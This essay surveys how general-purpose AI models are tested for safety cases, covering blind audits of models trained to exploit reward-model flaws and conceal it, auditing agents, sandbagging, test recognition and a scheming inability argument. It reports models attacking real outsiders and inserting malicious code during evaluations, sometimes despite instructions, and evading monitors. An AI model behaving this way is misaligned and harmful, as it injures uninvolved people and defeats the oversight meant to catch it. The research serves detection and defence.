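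General-purpose models also lack a complete specification. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers discover what such a model can do after they have trained it. They can't write a requirement for a capability they don't know about. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also update the model without notice.

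Even when a test exists, the answers can be hard to score. A labeller can see whether a photograph contains a stop sign, but experts may disagree about a research plan. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the usual standard of correctness for such work as "I know it when I see it". Developers often use another language model to score the answers, but it makes mistakes of its own.

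A vision-language-action driving model is an intermediate case. It takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language and outputs driving commands. Its developers can limit the roads and weather it operates in, but a passenger can still give it any instruction, including "ignore the stop sign".

### Which practices do which job

Developers of general-purpose models already do both kinds of work, usually under other names:

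| Practice | What the testers fix in advance | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon | The tasks and a threshold | Verification |
| Tests for listed misbehaviours, such as flattery or deception | The misbehaviour and how to score it | Verification |
| Open-ended red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave | A broad idea of harm | Validation |
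| Automated audits, in which one model probes another | Sometimes a list of situations to try | Mostly validation |
| Staged access, first for staff or selected customers and later for everyone | Who gets access, and how anyone will notice a failure | Validation |

Laboratories tend to call both verification and validation "evaluation". They use "verifiable rewards" to mean training rewards for answers that a program can check. Lee and colleagues propose a "validator", a tool that a government body or an accredited third party would use to check the safety case itself. They also describe traditional systems as "validated against fixed requirements", which is verification in the sense used here.

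A test for a dangerous capability, such as weapons development, differs from other verification because the model passes by failing the task, while the stop-sign detector passes by succeeding. The model may fail because it lacks the capability, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can.

Work on listed misbehaviours is the more advanced of the two tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that search for training methods to reduce one failure at a time. For ten common failures, including deception and flattery, the best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents worked only on failures that people had already named and built a way to measure.

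Aviation accidents are a reason to worry more about unlisted hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, all modern aircraft accidents caused by system failures came from failures in what they call requirements validation, the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and none came from a failure of verification. In their example, the Boeing 737 MAX, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

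### A blind search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a fault in a language model to test how well people could find it.

Their model exploited flaws in a reward model, a network that scores answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, for example giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. They left a few flaws out of this second stage to check whether the model had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model or only a set of separate habits.

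Four teams then examined the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams could inspect its internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model and did not find the objective.

Three successes in four attempts is encouraging but weak evidence that the search methods work. A method that works only a quarter of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding at least three times in four. All four teams also examined the same model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would do with a different objective. The fourth team may have failed partly because of skill or luck, but its more limited access is a plausible explanation, and outside evaluators often have no more access than it did.

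In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model and found it harder to question. In the original experiment, asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed something about the flaws in 11.4% of samples. In the replication, the same method almost never worked once the researchers had trained the model not to confess. They found a pattern of internal activity that appeared whenever the model exploited a flaw, but they knew what they were looking for and were unsure whether the pattern would have helped a team that did not.

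A blind game is also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes one with ten models and a single team of searchers, and concludes that such games reveal weaknesses in search methods but don't provide quantitative guarantees or a reliable safety case.

### Auditors that can start again

Researchers have replaced the human teams with agents, language models that use tools to investigate another model, because an agent can repeat a test with no memory of the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, tested one such agent on the game that Marks and colleagues had designed. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of several agents. Another agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found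 seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in copies of one model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

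| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse. The honesty tool often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri started from 106 prepared situations, many of them about sabotage. With its results, the agent found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found excessive concern for animals in 37, down from 60. The prepared list thus steered the search towards what its writers had in mind, so an automated audit is only partly validation.

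How the researchers trained the models affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and received stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which group a real model with an unintended objective would resemble.

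Repeating the audit to make up for a low success rate helps least with the behaviours that are hardest to find. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding the behaviour, at least one of five runs would find it 89% of the time. But in one set of models, the agent using conversation alone found a hidden hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would find it about 28% of the time.

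For a safety case, these percentages probably overstate how well the search works. The agent was not penalised for its nine wrong guesses, whereas a developer would have to investigate all ten. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. On the other hand, their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better.

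### An attack on a real person during a test

In July 2026, the danger that testers were studying affected people outside the tests. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models had also acted against outsiders during its cybersecurity evaluations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected with the test.

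The model's written reasoning called the people it was targeting simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether this belief explained the attack. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the task and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then did two things with each version:

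- They let the model continue the task, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that nobody could come to harm.
- They asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and break the rules. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

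Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Attacking outsiders is a foreseeable misbehaviour, and a developer might verify a model against it by asking the model whether such an attack is acceptable. Mythos 5 could have passed that test and still attacked. A test has to give the model a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that safety training may carry over less well to such tasks.

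Broader audits can miss such behaviour too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in one checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training. That checkpoint had a strong tendency to join in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The simulation was based on an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out during a test in July.

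AISI has since turned its incident into a written test. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model receives a cybersecurity task and could attack somebody unrelated to it. They tested eight models and found the same behaviour in models other than Mythos 5. Developers can now verify new models against these scenarios, just as a carmaker can test for shadows on signs once a road test has revealed the problem.

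### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use because its input can contain clues that it is being tested, whereas a stop-sign detector responds to a picture in the same way on a test bench as on the road. In the AISI experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that somebody might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. This makes the best result in the experiment one of the hardest to interpret. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often.

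The effect on a clean test is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the test scenarios and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining scenarios are informative, so after $n$ scenarios without misbehaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is about

$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

If a model passes 300 test scenarios without a failure and recognises none of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound rises to 10%. Testers can estimate the share recognised, $r$, by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the true share may be higher if the model notices clues that its reasoning doesn't mention.

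More realistic tests should lower $r$. Petri generates the instructions, tools and program code that surround the model under test. Anthropic reports that, in audits for cheating on tasks, giving Petri real ones raised its success rate in comparisons of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%, though the improved scenarios were still judged less realistic about two-thirds of the time. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier audits.

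A model can also mistake reality for a simulation, as one did in July when it treated real people as part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss misbehaviour in a test even if the model correctly stated that nothing was real, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during ordinary use. This advice seems right, because if a model attacks whenever it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, the safety of real people depends on it never reaching that conclusion by mistake.

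*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators working within a company could look at test results from throughout training. If a model's tendency to misbehave rises and then falls sharply, that deserves attention, because the model may have learned to hide the behaviour instead of losing it.

### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

If developers can't list every way a model might misbehave, they can try to show that it lacks the ability to do serious damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for safety cases for the most advanced models, includes such inability arguments. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

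The argument has two premises. To cause severe harm ($H$), a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans ($S$) and an awareness of its own situation ($A$), and Gemini lacks at least one of these:

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A.$$

DeepMind's scheming inability safety case rests on two premises. If both are true, Gemini can't cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of each premise. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, using the Assurance 2.0 framework.

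They doubted the first premise because people have caused enormous damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. The accident doesn't show how a schemer would get past its supervisors, but one change approved in the ordinary way was able to cause damage on this scale. A model might need much less stealth to get one bad change approved than to run a long secret campaign.

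The second premise rests on test results. The reviewers judged that these gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does badly on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers also noted that developers are trying to build some of the abilities that the argument requires the model to lack, so the case needs a statement of what would invalidate it.

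Some of this criticism is harsh for a research paper, because the reviewers applied the standards of a real release decision. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. They also praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and uncertainties, which made such a detailed review possible.

Robin Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, and the result fits the view that he and Rushby had already published. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they write that red teaming, random testing and similar checks from outside a model "deliver very low confidence". They want a theory that explains how to infer claims about real use from measured results. Such a theory would have to deal with sandbagging, for example, because a model that deliberately underperforms can produce the evidence that an inability argument needs. An inability argument is more convincing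 if the model falls far short of a dangerous capability even after independent testers have tried hard to draw it out.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies methods from established safety engineering to a case about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. Its case study draws on theoretical sketches of earlier safety cases, which suggests that there is little practical experience in this area.

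### Arguing from a bounded use

Alternatively, developers can give the model a limited job and make the safety case about that job. Lee and colleagues demonstrate their templates on a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Its users, documents and possible errors are much easier to list than those of a general chatbot. The developers can also compare its decisions with those of the process it replaces, although that process may never have had a safety case.

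In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) build a safety argument for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator. They list nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and consider what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. They use one GSN pattern to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions and another to argue that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

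All of this supports the branch of the argument that covers listed failures. The same words can be safe or dangerous depending on the traffic, so each test must specify the traffic scene as well as the instruction. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work. The present case therefore does not cover a passenger who says "you can ignore that sign, they're shooting a film here", and a list of nine manoeuvres cannot show how often passengers say such things.

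Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a bounded use more readily than an inability argument. They distinguish "safe AI" from the "safe use of AI", and in their 2025 position paper they call aligning an opaque model intractable. They recommend that developers treat the model as an untrusted part and check it from outside. In a car, a fairly simple check in conventional software can stop the car from reversing when a sensor detects something behind it, whatever the passenger has said and however the model has interpreted it.

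Checking is harder for a model that does open-ended work on a computer, because the check may itself need a language model. After its own incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's mistaken reasoning made the actions look justified. A check that relies on the model's explanation can therefore fail when the model does. Instructions are not a dependable limit either, as the three attacks in 25 runs showed.

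A limit on what the model can reach doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. If a test computer has no connection to the internet, a model running on it can't use the internet to attack a stranger, whether or not it believes the stranger is real. Järviniemi and colleagues call it essential to secure test environments so that models could not cause outside harm even if they tried. But many jobs people want these models to do require the internet, so a safety case for those jobs has to rely on weaker limits.
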